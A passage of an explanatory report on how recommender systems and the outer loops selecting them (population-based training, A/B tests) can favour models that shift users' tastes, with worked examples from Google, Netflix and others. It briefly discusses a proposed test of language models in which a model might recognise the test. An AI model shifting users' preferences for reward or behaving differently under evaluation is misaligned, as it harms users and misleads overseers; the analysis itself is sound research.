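Defecting is better by ½ in any given situation, but the averages hide this. The shares also imply how often the learner cooperated. In the long run, it must switch into cooperation as often as it switches out, so if c is its rate of cooperation,

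0.07c = 0.43(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.86, in line with the observed rates.

The pattern can sustain itself. While the learner is mostly cooperating, its occasional random defections earn ½, so its estimate for defecting rises until it passes the one for cooperating. The learner then switches to defecting. After the first step, each defection earns −½, so its estimate for defecting falls. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes, because the learner rarely cooperates. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and the learner returns to it.

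The failure also depended on how the runs began. The researchers set the learner's initial state to "cooperated" and gave it an invented memory of defecting after a defection and getting −½. Without this start, it always learned to defect. Even with it, 20 of the 30 runs ended in defection. The experiment is good evidence that a myopic learner can make this error and keep making it, but little evidence of how often this would happen under ordinary conditions.

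The economists Banchio and Mantegazza found the same error in a different setting. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Neither remembers past moves, so they cannot threaten to punish a defection, yet they cooperate much of the time. Each learns the value of cooperating mainly while the other is cooperating, and the value of defecting partly while both are defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza use the model to explain how pricing algorithms could keep prices high without anyone intending it.

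They also derived how much exploration prevents the error. In a continuous-time approximation in which both players start with the same estimates, the players always end up defecting if the share of random moves is at least

1 − √(cost / benefit),

where the cost is what a player gives up by cooperating and the benefit is what the other player gains. Below this threshold, the outcome depends on where they start. In the dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, the cost is ½ and the benefit is 1, which would put the threshold at about 0.29. Their learner moved at random 10% of the time. The formula isn't strictly about their test, since a learner's past self is not a second player, but both the low exploration and the sensitivity to the starting point fit.

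In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend on their overall policy as well as on the action they take. Their leading example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone predicts your choice and uses the prediction to decide how much money to put in a box before you choose. Its rewards are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, multiplied by ten, with ten then added. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it gradually stops exploring, it can settle only on a policy where every action it takes is the best available given that policy. Steady cooperation doesn't qualify, because a steady cooperator would gain by defecting. This agrees with the failed runs, where the learner kept leaving cooperation and coming back to it.

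### Could a click model make the same error?

A click model retrained on its own logs could make this error under two conditions. Past recommendations must have changed something about users that affects their clicks but isn't in the model's inputs. The system must also tend to show each user the same kind of item repeatedly.

Suppose new users click 5% of outrage stories and 6% of ordinary news. After a few weeks of outrage stories, they click 12% of outrage stories and still 6% of ordinary news. If 80% of the outrage stories in the log went to people who had already acquired the taste, the average click rate for outrage is

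0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 5% = 10.6%.

A model without access to users' histories would predict that everyone, including new users, clicks on 10.6% of outrage stories and 6% of news stories. A greedy system would then show new users outrage stories. At first it would get one fewer click per hundred showings than it would with news, but it would get six more once their tastes had changed. A long-horizon recommender might choose the same policy for the later gain, whereas the greedy system adopts it because it misestimates the chance of the next click.

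The same error can also benefit users. If clickbait makes people distrust a feed, much of the clickbait in the log will have been shown to people who already distrusted the feed. The model will then underestimate how often trusting users would click on clickbait, and may show them less of it.

A model that takes a user's recent history as input can distinguish new users from habituated ones, which removes the error in the outrage example. Other changes, such as boredom or what people expect the feed to do next, are harder to capture in a history. Bell and colleagues give the example of someone who would like to watch a cat video but avoids it because her recommendations would soon be full of them. Her response depends on the system's policy as well as on the video.

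The inverse-probability weights that Krauth and colleagues use in CAFL can also help. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the learner mostly cooperates, each rare defection would get a weight of 20 and each cooperative move a weight of about 1.05. Both averages would then cover the same mix of situations, and the average for defection would correctly be ½ higher. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the error disappears if the learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which these weights achieve on average. However, the weights cannot help a purely greedy system.

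None of these papers examines a real platform's click data for the error. The mechanism is plausible for a simple model with few inputs, but probably weaker for the large models used in today's feeds.

### The toy news site

The third environment has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit, and a list of interests, which determines what they click. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks an article. Two things then change:

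- The loyalty of that type of user rises by 0.03 times their interest in the top article, or falls if their interest is negative.
- Their interest in the top article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales their interests to a fixed overall length, so interest in the other topics shrinks slightly.

The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, and the change in interests produces concept shift. In the equations, the top article doesn't affect the current click, so the recommender can influence only later clicks.

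The recommender was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained to predict which type of article the user would click. It picked the top article at random in proportion to its predictions, so it was myopic but not strictly greedy. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected learners by accuracy and copied them without perturbing their settings.

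With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. A single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

A recommender that learns faster also starts showing people what they like sooner, which makes them more loyal, so faster change doesn't by itself show that the outer loop was selecting for it. The researchers therefore compared the shift at equal accuracy. The outer loop led to less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

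This comparison is better, but accuracy is partly a result of the shift. One recommender may reach 70% because it predicts ten types of user well, and another because only one type is left. To separate the effect of faster learning from that of changing the audience, the researchers could have run the same outer loop but scored each learner on a fixed set of users. Changing the audience would then not have improved a learner's score, so any remaining extra shift would have come from faster learning.

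The reported accuracies also don't fit the printed equations. If interests have a fixed length of 1 and the softmax rule turns them into click probabilities over ten topics, no topic can exceed about 24%, so no recommender could be right 60% of the time on average. Either the code scaled interests differently or the paper measures accuracy in some other way.

Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built the shift into the environment, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. Showing an article there always makes users more interested in its topic, so the experiment can test only whether an outer loop adds to the shift. The pattern held for other rates of change, as long as the initial audience was roughly balanced and loyalty changed faster than interests.

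### Rotating learners between environments

The researchers propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's evaluations, no learner returns to a copy before its next evaluation. If a learner changes an environment, any benefit then goes to the learners that arrive later, which are its competitors.

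In the five-learner example, swapping reverses the outcome. Suppose only A defects, and it gets ½. It then moves to a copy of the environment where the last learner cooperated, and gets ½ again. The cooperator that takes A's old place gets −1. The outer loop then replaces that cooperator with a copy of a defector, so defection spreads.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behavior to almost the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and an interval of one, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Context swapping also worked for Q-learning. The learner defected most of the time in every run because the previous action in its current environment was no longer its own.

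On the toy news site, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies start with identical users but diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next.

How long the changes last may also matter. In the unit tests, an action affects only the next step, so a learner that moves on loses the benefit, but on the news site, users' loyalty and interests keep their new values. With 20 copies, a learner returns every 20 steps to an audience it helped to change, and the outer loop scores it again after each return.

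Context swapping also removes only the reward for causing a shift. Every article at the top of the page still raises interest in its topic, whichever learner chose it. If most of the extra shift came from faster learning, removing the reward would have made little difference. So the failure of context swapping is also a reason to doubt that the outer loop was selecting for shift in the news experiment. The unit tests are stronger evidence that outer loops can reveal a hidden incentive, because the undesired behavior there cannot be a side effect of better predictions.

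A company could not easily use context swapping on a live platform. It would need many groups of users that don't influence one another, and it would have to rotate models among those groups faster than it evaluates the models. If a change in taste takes months to increase clicks, the company would have to wait at least that long before returning a model to users it had influenced.

### Testing a trained model

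The unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, so they can't be applied directly to a model that has already been trained. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the paper's authors, discusses this problem and proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models. ("HI-ADS" stands for hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift.) Researchers could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. They could instead train the model further on the game with a discount factor of 0. The author would regard cooperation after such training as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous, though a model might also recognize the test, since the paper is probably in its training data. The proposal reports no results.

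The problem is simpler for a click model because it cannot choose between cooperating and defecting until someone trains it on the game. A company that wanted to use the test would have to apply it to its whole training procedure, including the steps where engineers tune models and decide which to keep.

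## Choosing models by long-run A/B tests: a second, slower optimizer

Companies also select recommenders through A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of its system, compares the versions on some metric after days or weeks, and launches the best one to everyone. The next test starts from the winner. Even if every version looks only at the next click, this cycle can favor one that changes its users, as long as the change improves the metric before the test ends.

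### How a version gets launched

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules that Netflix and other companies use. The simplest is to launch whichever version does best on a "north star" metric, such as revenue or long-term retention (whether users stay). Under a stricter rule, companies consider only versions that beat the current one by a statistically significant margin. They may also use a proxy metric, which responds more clearly in a short test, and guardrail metrics, which block a launch if, for example, the app crashes more often.

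Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe four levels of metrics that cover different time spans, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The ranking formula uses predictions such as the chance that a user will click an item. A launch test compares clicks, impressions or content quality, typically over one or two weeks. Teams may have goals for the next 6 to 12 months, such as more daily active users than in a holdout group, which doesn't receive the new features. Above these are goals for a whole team or company, such as revenue. A company with year-long goals can therefore still use a recommender that counts only the next click.

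Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more. Facebook and similar platforms also keep holdout groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many launches (Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

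### How far this resembles an outer loop

In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training revealed hidden incentives by copying the learners with the best results. A company's testing program has the same basic parts as any outer loop:

| Part of an outer loop | On a platform |
|---|---|
| Learner | A model trained on immediate responses |
| Variation | Changes that engineers propose |
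| Interval | The length of the test |
| Score | The launch metric |
| Selection | Launching the winner to all users |
| Repetition | The next test, with the winner as the version to beat |

But the selection is weaker in several ways. A test compares a handful of versions, while the largest simulated population had 1,000 learners. Companies run many tests, but most change different parts of the product, so they don't select repeatedly on the same trait. The metrics are noisy, and most tests are short. People also make the final decision, and the workshop participants agreed that decision-makers weigh costs and benefits the metrics don't capture.

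Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training copies parameters many times during training. A launch may copy a model's parameters once, but daily retraining soon replaces them. Only the design lasts, such as the model's inputs or the weights in the scoring formula.

A company could select faster than the simulated loop in one respect, because its engineers can propose versions they expect to raise retention, whereas population-based training perturbs settings at random. An engineer who knows that users form habits can design a version specifically to encourage habit formation.

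Netflix has even applied selection to the decision rules it uses to pick winners in A/B tests. Chou and colleagues replayed 123 past tests to see which rule would have produced the largest total gain in the north star metric. They picked each test's winner using part of the data and measured its effect on the rest, because a version that wins partly by luck looks better than it is in the data used to pick it. A new rule would have increased the gain by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

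### The two-topic example as a test

The user in the two-topic example is at first more likely to click on topic A (probability 0.60) than topic B (0.50), but her taste for topic B grows faster. Suppose a company tests two recommenders on users like her. Both are greedy, meaning they optimize only for the next click. Version A predicts both probabilities correctly and shows topic A. Version B wrongly predicts 0.45 for topic A, so it shows topic B.

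The winner depends on when the company reads the result and what it counts:

| Reading | Version A | Version B | Winner | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate at the first showing | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | about 380 |
| Total clicks over 20 showings | 13.2 | 13.4 | B | about 2,100 |
| Click rate after 20 showings | 0.73 | 0.90 | B | about 80 |

The last column gives the number of users needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A company that measures only the final click rate would therefore detect B's advantage even in a small test. It would then launch B, which changed its users more and started out with the worse predictions.

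Version B wins because the users it changed click more. The change itself doesn't count toward the metric, so if those users had changed just as much but clicked less, B would have lost. Carroll and colleagues note that standard engagement metrics assign no value to a preference shift, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still perform well as long as she stayed engaged.

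### When a test can select for change

For B to win, each user has to stay in one arm. If the company picked a version at random for every showing, both versions would serve users with the same mixed history. A would then win, averaging 63% clicks over 20 rounds to B's 58%. Something similar can happen by accident when a website recognizes visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, because a visitor who deletes her cookies looks like a new user and may end up in the other arm. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, lists cookie stability among the problems with long tests, as well as survivorship bias, which arises when the users who remain differ from those who left.

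Leaving out users who quit (survivorship bias) can reverse the decision a company makes from an A/B test. In the earlier example of a service with 100 users, 25 reluctant clickers quit and the click rate rose from 60% to 67%. If the company divides clicks by the 100 users it started with, the rate falls to 50%. Counting only active users would therefore lead it to launch the version that drove people away. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, similarly warn that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but still produce less total value because users leave.

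The test also has to last long enough. In the two-topic example, B's total clicks pass A's only at the nineteenth showing, so a test half as long would select A. The workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. Many tests end before then. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended.

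Finally, the trait that made a version win has to survive retraining. Version B wins because of an error about topic A, and it never corrects the error because it never shows topic A. After the launch, the company might retrain it on logs from all users, many of whom have seen topic A. The retrained model would predict that new users prefer topic A and show them that topic instead, though it would probably keep showing topic B to users whose taste for it had already grown. A larger weight on some predicted response would be more durable, because retraining updates the prediction but leaves that weight unchanged.

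### How large the test has to be

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users per arm:

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² × variance / effect².

Here z is the threshold for significance, 1.96 in the most common kind of test, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. (The table above uses the same formula, with the sum of the two arms' variances in place of twice the variance.)

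Effects on retention are usually far smaller than in the two-topic example. Suppose 80% of users return in a given week, and a new version eventually raises this to 80.1%. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the company needs

2 × 2.8² × 0.16 / 0.001² ≈ 2.5 million users per arm.

If the effect takes a month to reach half its size and follows an exponential curve, only about 28% of it will have appeared after two weeks. Detecting that much would take 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect, or about 33 million per arm. The median test in one Netflix program that Chou analyzed had about 5 million users per arm, and the largest had about 25 million.

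Even noisy tests can favor versions with better long-run retention. With 2.5 million users per arm, the two-week test would reach significance only about 12% of the time, but a company that launched whichever version was ahead would pick the one with better long-run retention about 78% of the time. Over many tests of similar changes, this weak preference could add up, though no one has shown that it has done so for changes in users' tastes.

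### Google's study of ads blindness

A team at Google measured how its choices changed users, then used the results to change those choices. Showing more ads on a search page can raise revenue in a short test, but users may learn to ignore ads. The team called this "ads blindness" and called the opposite, a growing willingness to click on ads, "ads sightedness".

An ordinary long test can't isolate this learning. Showing fewer ads immediately changes the number of clicks, whatever users have learned, and this direct effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) say that even small variations can hide the learned effect. They found it practically impossible to correct for these variations with statistical models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

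The first design has three stages. First, two groups of users see the same version, to check that the groups behave alike. One group then gets version A and the other version B, usually for about three months. Finally, both groups see the same version again. Any remaining difference in their clicks must come from what they saw before, because they now see the same thing. The drawback is that the company learns nothing until the second stage is over.

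The other design gives results while the test is still running. One group always gets B. Each day, the company also draws a new group from a large pool of users who normally get A and shows them B for that day only. Both groups see B that day, but only the first group is used to it.

In the two-topic example, users who had seen topic B 20 times would click on it with probability 0.90, while users drawn from the pool would still click on it with probability 0.50, so the learned change is 0.40. An ordinary same-day comparison of the two versions would show a difference of only 0.17, because it compares one group's new taste for B with the other group's taste for A.

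Facebook's test of borderline videos, described earlier, lacked such a comparison. Google's design measures something close to concept shift, since it compares how people with different histories respond to the same system. But it measures whole groups rather than individuals, so some of the difference could come from who remains in each group. Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether their results reflected a bias in long-lived cookies. They think this is unlikely, partly because ad quality predicted the results and there is no obvious reason it would predict a cookie bias.

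They tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, roughly along the curve

change after time t = L × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. The same k fitted all ten changes reasonably well, so users learned at a similar pace whether they were becoming more or less willing to click. According to the team's paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the direction depended on the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked, including how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were.

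Following this work, Google changed its ad auction's ranking formula in 2011 to count the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

As a hypothetical example, suppose halving the number of ads cuts ad clicks by 20% at first, because users rarely clicked on the removed ads. If users then become 25% more willing to click on the remaining ads, total clicks return to their original level (0.80 × 1.25 = 1). A short test would measure only the 20% loss, so a company relying on it would reject the change.

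This is a documented case of a company choosing a system partly by how it changes users. Google's three-month studies were too slow and expensive for routine use, so the team built a model that predicts users' learned response from quality measures available in a short test. The team made this prediction part of its launch metric, so Google could use short tests to favor versions for their expected effect on users' later behavior.

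Here the selection seems to have benefited users, who got fewer and better ads, because good ads made people more willing to click. The metric would also have rewarded a less welcome way of getting people to click, if one had worked. The team's models covered changes to ad ranking and ad load but not to page design, where they found users' responses much harder to predict. The study concerns willingness to click on ads, so it doesn't show whether selection has changed people's tastes in news or videos.

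Other companies have looked for similar learning. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behavior changes over time under different ads. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a way to estimate learning within an ordinary experiment. Microsoft has used this method to detect learning in many tests. Seasonal changes in a version's effect can look like learning under this method, but large errors of this kind are rare, according to the paper.

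### Predicting the long run from a short test

A company can choose models by their long-term results without running longer tests if it can predict those results from short-term ones. Such a prediction is called a *surrogate index*. The company uses past data to fit a function that predicts a later outcome, such as retention after six months, from early measurements. It then applies the function to users in a new test and compares the average predictions for the two arms.

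*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the method. First, among users with the same early measurements, long-term outcomes must not depend on which version they had. Second, the relationship between early measurements and long-term outcomes must be the same in the new test as in the past data.

The two-topic example violates the first assumption. After five showings, version A averages 3.1 clicks per user and version B averages 2.7. A surrogate that predicts later clicks from early ones would select A, although B's users will soon click more. Two users with three early clicks each can click different amounts later, depending on which topic they clicked. A better surrogate would also record the topic, or be fitted to past experiments in which people acquired a taste for B.

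In practice, simple surrogates often work well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 test arms at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. However, the surrogate identified 79% of the versions that deserved a launch by the 63-day results in one comparison, and 65% in another. These figures are compatible because most versions make no clear difference. Suppose 10 of 100 versions deserve a launch, and the surrogate finds seven of them and wrongly adds two others. It is right about 95 versions but misses three of the ten that deserve a launch. Some of the missed versions may have effects that grow over time, and others may just be noise.

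Smaller tests push companies back toward clicks. The Netflix program that Chou analyzed wants to increase "plays", but clicks respond more clearly: about 60% of the tested versions had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. He derived the mixture of the two that would produce the largest gain in plays:

| Users per arm | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
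| About 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| About 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

A company can therefore have good statistical reasons to judge a small test entirely by clicks, even though it cares about a later outcome. Plays are also measured within the test, so combining them with clicks doesn't show whether a version has changed users over months.

Long-term predictions can also go into the recommender itself. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify bandit that recommends new podcasts according to how much it predicts users will engage with them over the next 60 days. It updates its predictions each day as more of that engagement becomes visible. After a successful A/B test, the idea became a core part of Spotify's recommender. This bandit isn't fully myopic, since a podcast that becomes a habit earns more reward than one that gets a single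 click, but it doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations to create the habit. Another Spotify bandit, which sets the mix of music and podcasts, uses a short-term reward. Spotify deployed it in March 2025 after an A/B test showed gains in engagement, according to *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025).

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, from Google, explains why designers need such substitutes. The long-term goal is for users to return to the platform, but returns are rare and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. The researchers therefore searched behavior logs for immediate signals that predict returns.

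A surrogate can stop predicting the long-run outcome once a team tries to raise it. One workshop participant described a hypothetical team that learns that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. The team starts sending users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but for a reason that may have no connection to engagement on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

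### What companies have launched and measured

Participants in the same workshop largely agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-term ones. If so, longer tests would change the winner only occasionally. But systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies usually stop tests when early results are bad, so they seldom learn whether those results would have reversed. Changes to content quality are among the known exceptions. The table includes three such reversals and two cases in which only the size of the effect changed.

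| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |
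| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily active users up 7% | Daily active users up 2.5% |
| The music service Pandora varied its number of ads | Effects visible at two months | Effects up to more than twice as large after a year |

In the first three cases, a short test judged by activity would have favored the version that did worse later. YouTube made a similar trade in 2012, when it began optimizing for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

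These are records of activity, so the explanation for each reversal is an inference. Viewers who saw fewer tabloid-style videos may have lost their taste for them or come to trust YouTube more. The retrained model may also have found other videos they liked, which would have raised watch time without any change in taste. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison like Google's, in which both groups see the same thing after months of different treatment.

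Many published tests are too short to support claims about the long run. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a new model brought "sustained user value" on a short-video platform, but both the test and its retention metric covered seven days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a longer test at Pinterest, which ran from late April to late June 2025 with about 12 million users per group. The new model increased clicks on posts that users had saved earlier by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. This is good evidence that behavior changed over two months, but better reminders of old posts could produce that change without altering anyone's interests.

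The version being tested can also change during a longer test. Engineers may keep improving it, and a model that learns from its own data changes even if they leave it alone. The result then reflects a sequence of systems, so the company can't attribute it to the version it originally chose.

Even a perfect measure of retention wouldn't show whether users are glad they stayed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends independent surveys that ask users whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost self-control. A launch rule could include the answers as a guardrail. But Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect attitudes such as satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company would therefore probably need large holdout groups and many months to use such a rule.

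## When both arms of an A/B test learn from the same data

A company runs an A/B test to predict what would happen if it launched a new version to everyone. While the test runs, it usually keeps retraining the models in both arms on one pooled log of clicks. Each model therefore learns partly from the clicks of the other arm's users, so neither arm behaves quite as it would if it served everyone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. In their view, a test should include the feedback loop between a version and its own users, because that loop continues after a launch, but exclude the loop between the two versions, which ends when the company drops one.

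### A promoted category

Suppose a video platform tests a version that reserves 20 of every 100 slots for pottery videos. The control version starts out showing none. Users click on 12% of pottery videos and 8% of other videos, so before any retraining a control user clicks on 8.0 of every 100 videos and a treatment user on

80 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.12 = 8.8.

The log of pottery clicks also helps a model work out who likes pottery. Suppose this adds 2 clicks per 100 videos to either version if all users supply such data, and 1 if half of them do. A full launch would then raise clicks from 8.0 to 10.8, a gain of 2.8. In an evenly split test with a shared log, both models gain 1 click from the treatment users' data. The control arm gets 9.0 clicks and the treatment arm 9.8, so the measured gain is only 0.8.

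This follows a model by Brennan and colleagues in which a user's expected response is

β + δM + (the sum of w × γ over all users).

Here β is the direct effect of her version, M is the number of items and δ is what each extra item is worth. The weight w measures how relevant another person's data are to her recommendations, and γ measures how useful data from that person's version are to hers.

They compare three alternatives to the ordinary test:

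- In a data-diverted test, each model trains only on clicks from its own arm.
- In a cluster-randomized test, the company assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one version, so that most of the data relevant to a user come from her own arm.
- In a user-corpus co-diverted test, the company divides the items as well as the users, and each arm's users see only that arm's items.

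For the pottery example, the model gives these clicks per 100 videos:

| Design | Control | Treatment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version serving everyone (the true effect) | 8.0 | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| Shared log | 9.0 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Separate logs | 8.0 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Clusters, if 30% of the relevant data comes from other clusters | 8.3 | 10.5 | 2.2 |

Separate logs still understate the gain because the treatment model learns from half as many pottery clicks as it would after a launch. Dividing both the logs and the items would also give a gap of 1.8, provided that halving the catalog reduced clicks by the same number in both versions.

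Brennan and colleagues also simulated the designs, using an adapted version of the Princeton simulation in which users can decline every item. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took items under an algorithm. All three alternatives reduced the bias. In the main comparison, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. The other two sometimes introduced a bias in the opposite direction, but clustering didn't.

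### A test randomized by country

The field evidence comes from a test on a large global recommender in which the treatment promoted recently published content. The company randomized by country. If symbiosis bias occurred, the shared model would have learned from treatment users' clicks which new items people liked, and the control version would have started recommending those items too.

Brennan and colleagues measured how much each country's viewing had overlapped with that of the treated countries before the test. Control countries with more overlap had a larger increase in engagement with recent content, but among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that countries with more overlap were becoming more interested in recent content anyway. If they were, the treated countries should have shown the same pattern.

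The paper acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, and it doesn't estimate how far the leak distorted the test's result. Other routes are possible, such as people sharing videos across countries. Still, the pattern suggests that one arm's clicks can change what users in the other arm watch, although nobody deliberately changed the other arm's algorithm.

### What separation costs

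Randomizing by cluster makes a test less precise. Brennan and colleagues expect its typical error to grow by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of users per cluster. For a million users in 100 countries, that factor is 100. This is close to the worst case, in which everyone in a country behaves alike. The error grows less if people within a country vary independently.

Dividing the items has a different drawback, which Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured on a short-video platform in *The Price of Isolation*. They ran the same software in every arm, so any difference between arms came from the design. One group of viewers could see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators, and an equally large group could see them from 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on such posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. In a smaller arm, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators,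 viewing time was 29.8% lower. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

If both arms lose the same amount of viewing time, most of the loss cancels out of the comparison, but the test measures the new version in a worse feed than users would have after a launch. Shen and colleagues estimate that each arm needs 47% of viewers and creators to keep the loss of viewing time below 5%. The company could therefore run only one such test at a time.

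Separating the arms can also reveal effects that an ordinary test would miss. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used co-diversion on a platform with billions of users to test a recommender that reserved slots for new and rarely seen videos. Compared with the control, 119% more videos got over 100 positive responses in the week after their promotion ended, and about 50% more became large hits within three months. In an ordinary test, both arms could have recommended those videos, so the comparison would have hidden much of the benefit.

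Training each arm on its own log doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online advertising, where a model chooses an ad and bids for the space to show it. For two days, a reference model served all the traffic and learned only from its own data. It then split the traffic with an older model for another two days to create a pooled log. Five frozen models then ran side by side for three days. The cost per click was 19.58 in local currency for the reference model, 9.73 for a model trained on the pooled log and 10.74 for one trained only on the reference model's share of it. A third model, trained without the cases where the older model had bid more, came to 20.02. But the test covered one advertiser, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (13 to 32 for the reference model, 6 to 20 for the one trained on the pooled log), so the ranking could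 be partly chance.

### When the worse algorithm wins

A shared log can also make the better version look worse, which often matters more to companies than an error in the exact size of the effect. If users clicked on only 5.5% of promoted pottery videos at first, the promotion would directly reduce clicks by 0.5 per 100 videos. The shared-log test would show that loss, but launching the promotion would still increase clicks by 1.5 per 100 videos.

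Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when such reversals happen for bandit algorithms. They measure regret, the number of clicks an algorithm loses compared with always showing the best item. For example, a greedy algorithm might choose between two items that users click 80% and 20% of the time. It shows each once, then always shows the one with the better record. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the better item gets no click on its first showing and the worse one does. The better item's record then stays at zero, so the algorithm never shows it again and loses an average of 0.6 clicks per showing. Over 10,000 showings, this possibility alone adds an average of 240 clicks to its regret.

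A well-tuned exploring algorithm keeps checking both items, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of showings. If the two algorithms share a log, the explorer's trial showings correct the greedy algorithm's records, so the greedy algorithm doesn't need to run trials of its own. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the explorer's regret keeps growing because of its trials. The greedy algorithm wins the test, although it would do much worse if the company launched it to everyone.

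The test still picks the right winner, on average, if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, because that algorithm wastes showings on poor items whether or not the arms share data. Li and colleagues prove this for UCB algorithms and for algorithms that show a random item in a shrinking share of rounds.

In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, early luck determined which items became popular under a greedy recommender, and that recommender got fewer clicks than one that explored. A company choosing between them by clicks would keep the exploring version if each learned from its own log. If they shared a log, the company might keep the greedy version, which tends to concentrate attention on a few items.

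The direction of the bias depends on which version supplies the useful data. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that limited tests often favor the version with the most traffic, usually the control. It notes that a new version may need a full launch before it gathers enough data or influences what creators make.

Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign for companies that increase a new version's traffic in steps. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the winner may be relying on the other version's exploration. But in their simulation, the combined losses of the two algorithms rose sharply only when the greedy one had about 96% of the traffic, so a company whose last step before full launch was an even split would have had no warning.

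### Weighting the shared log

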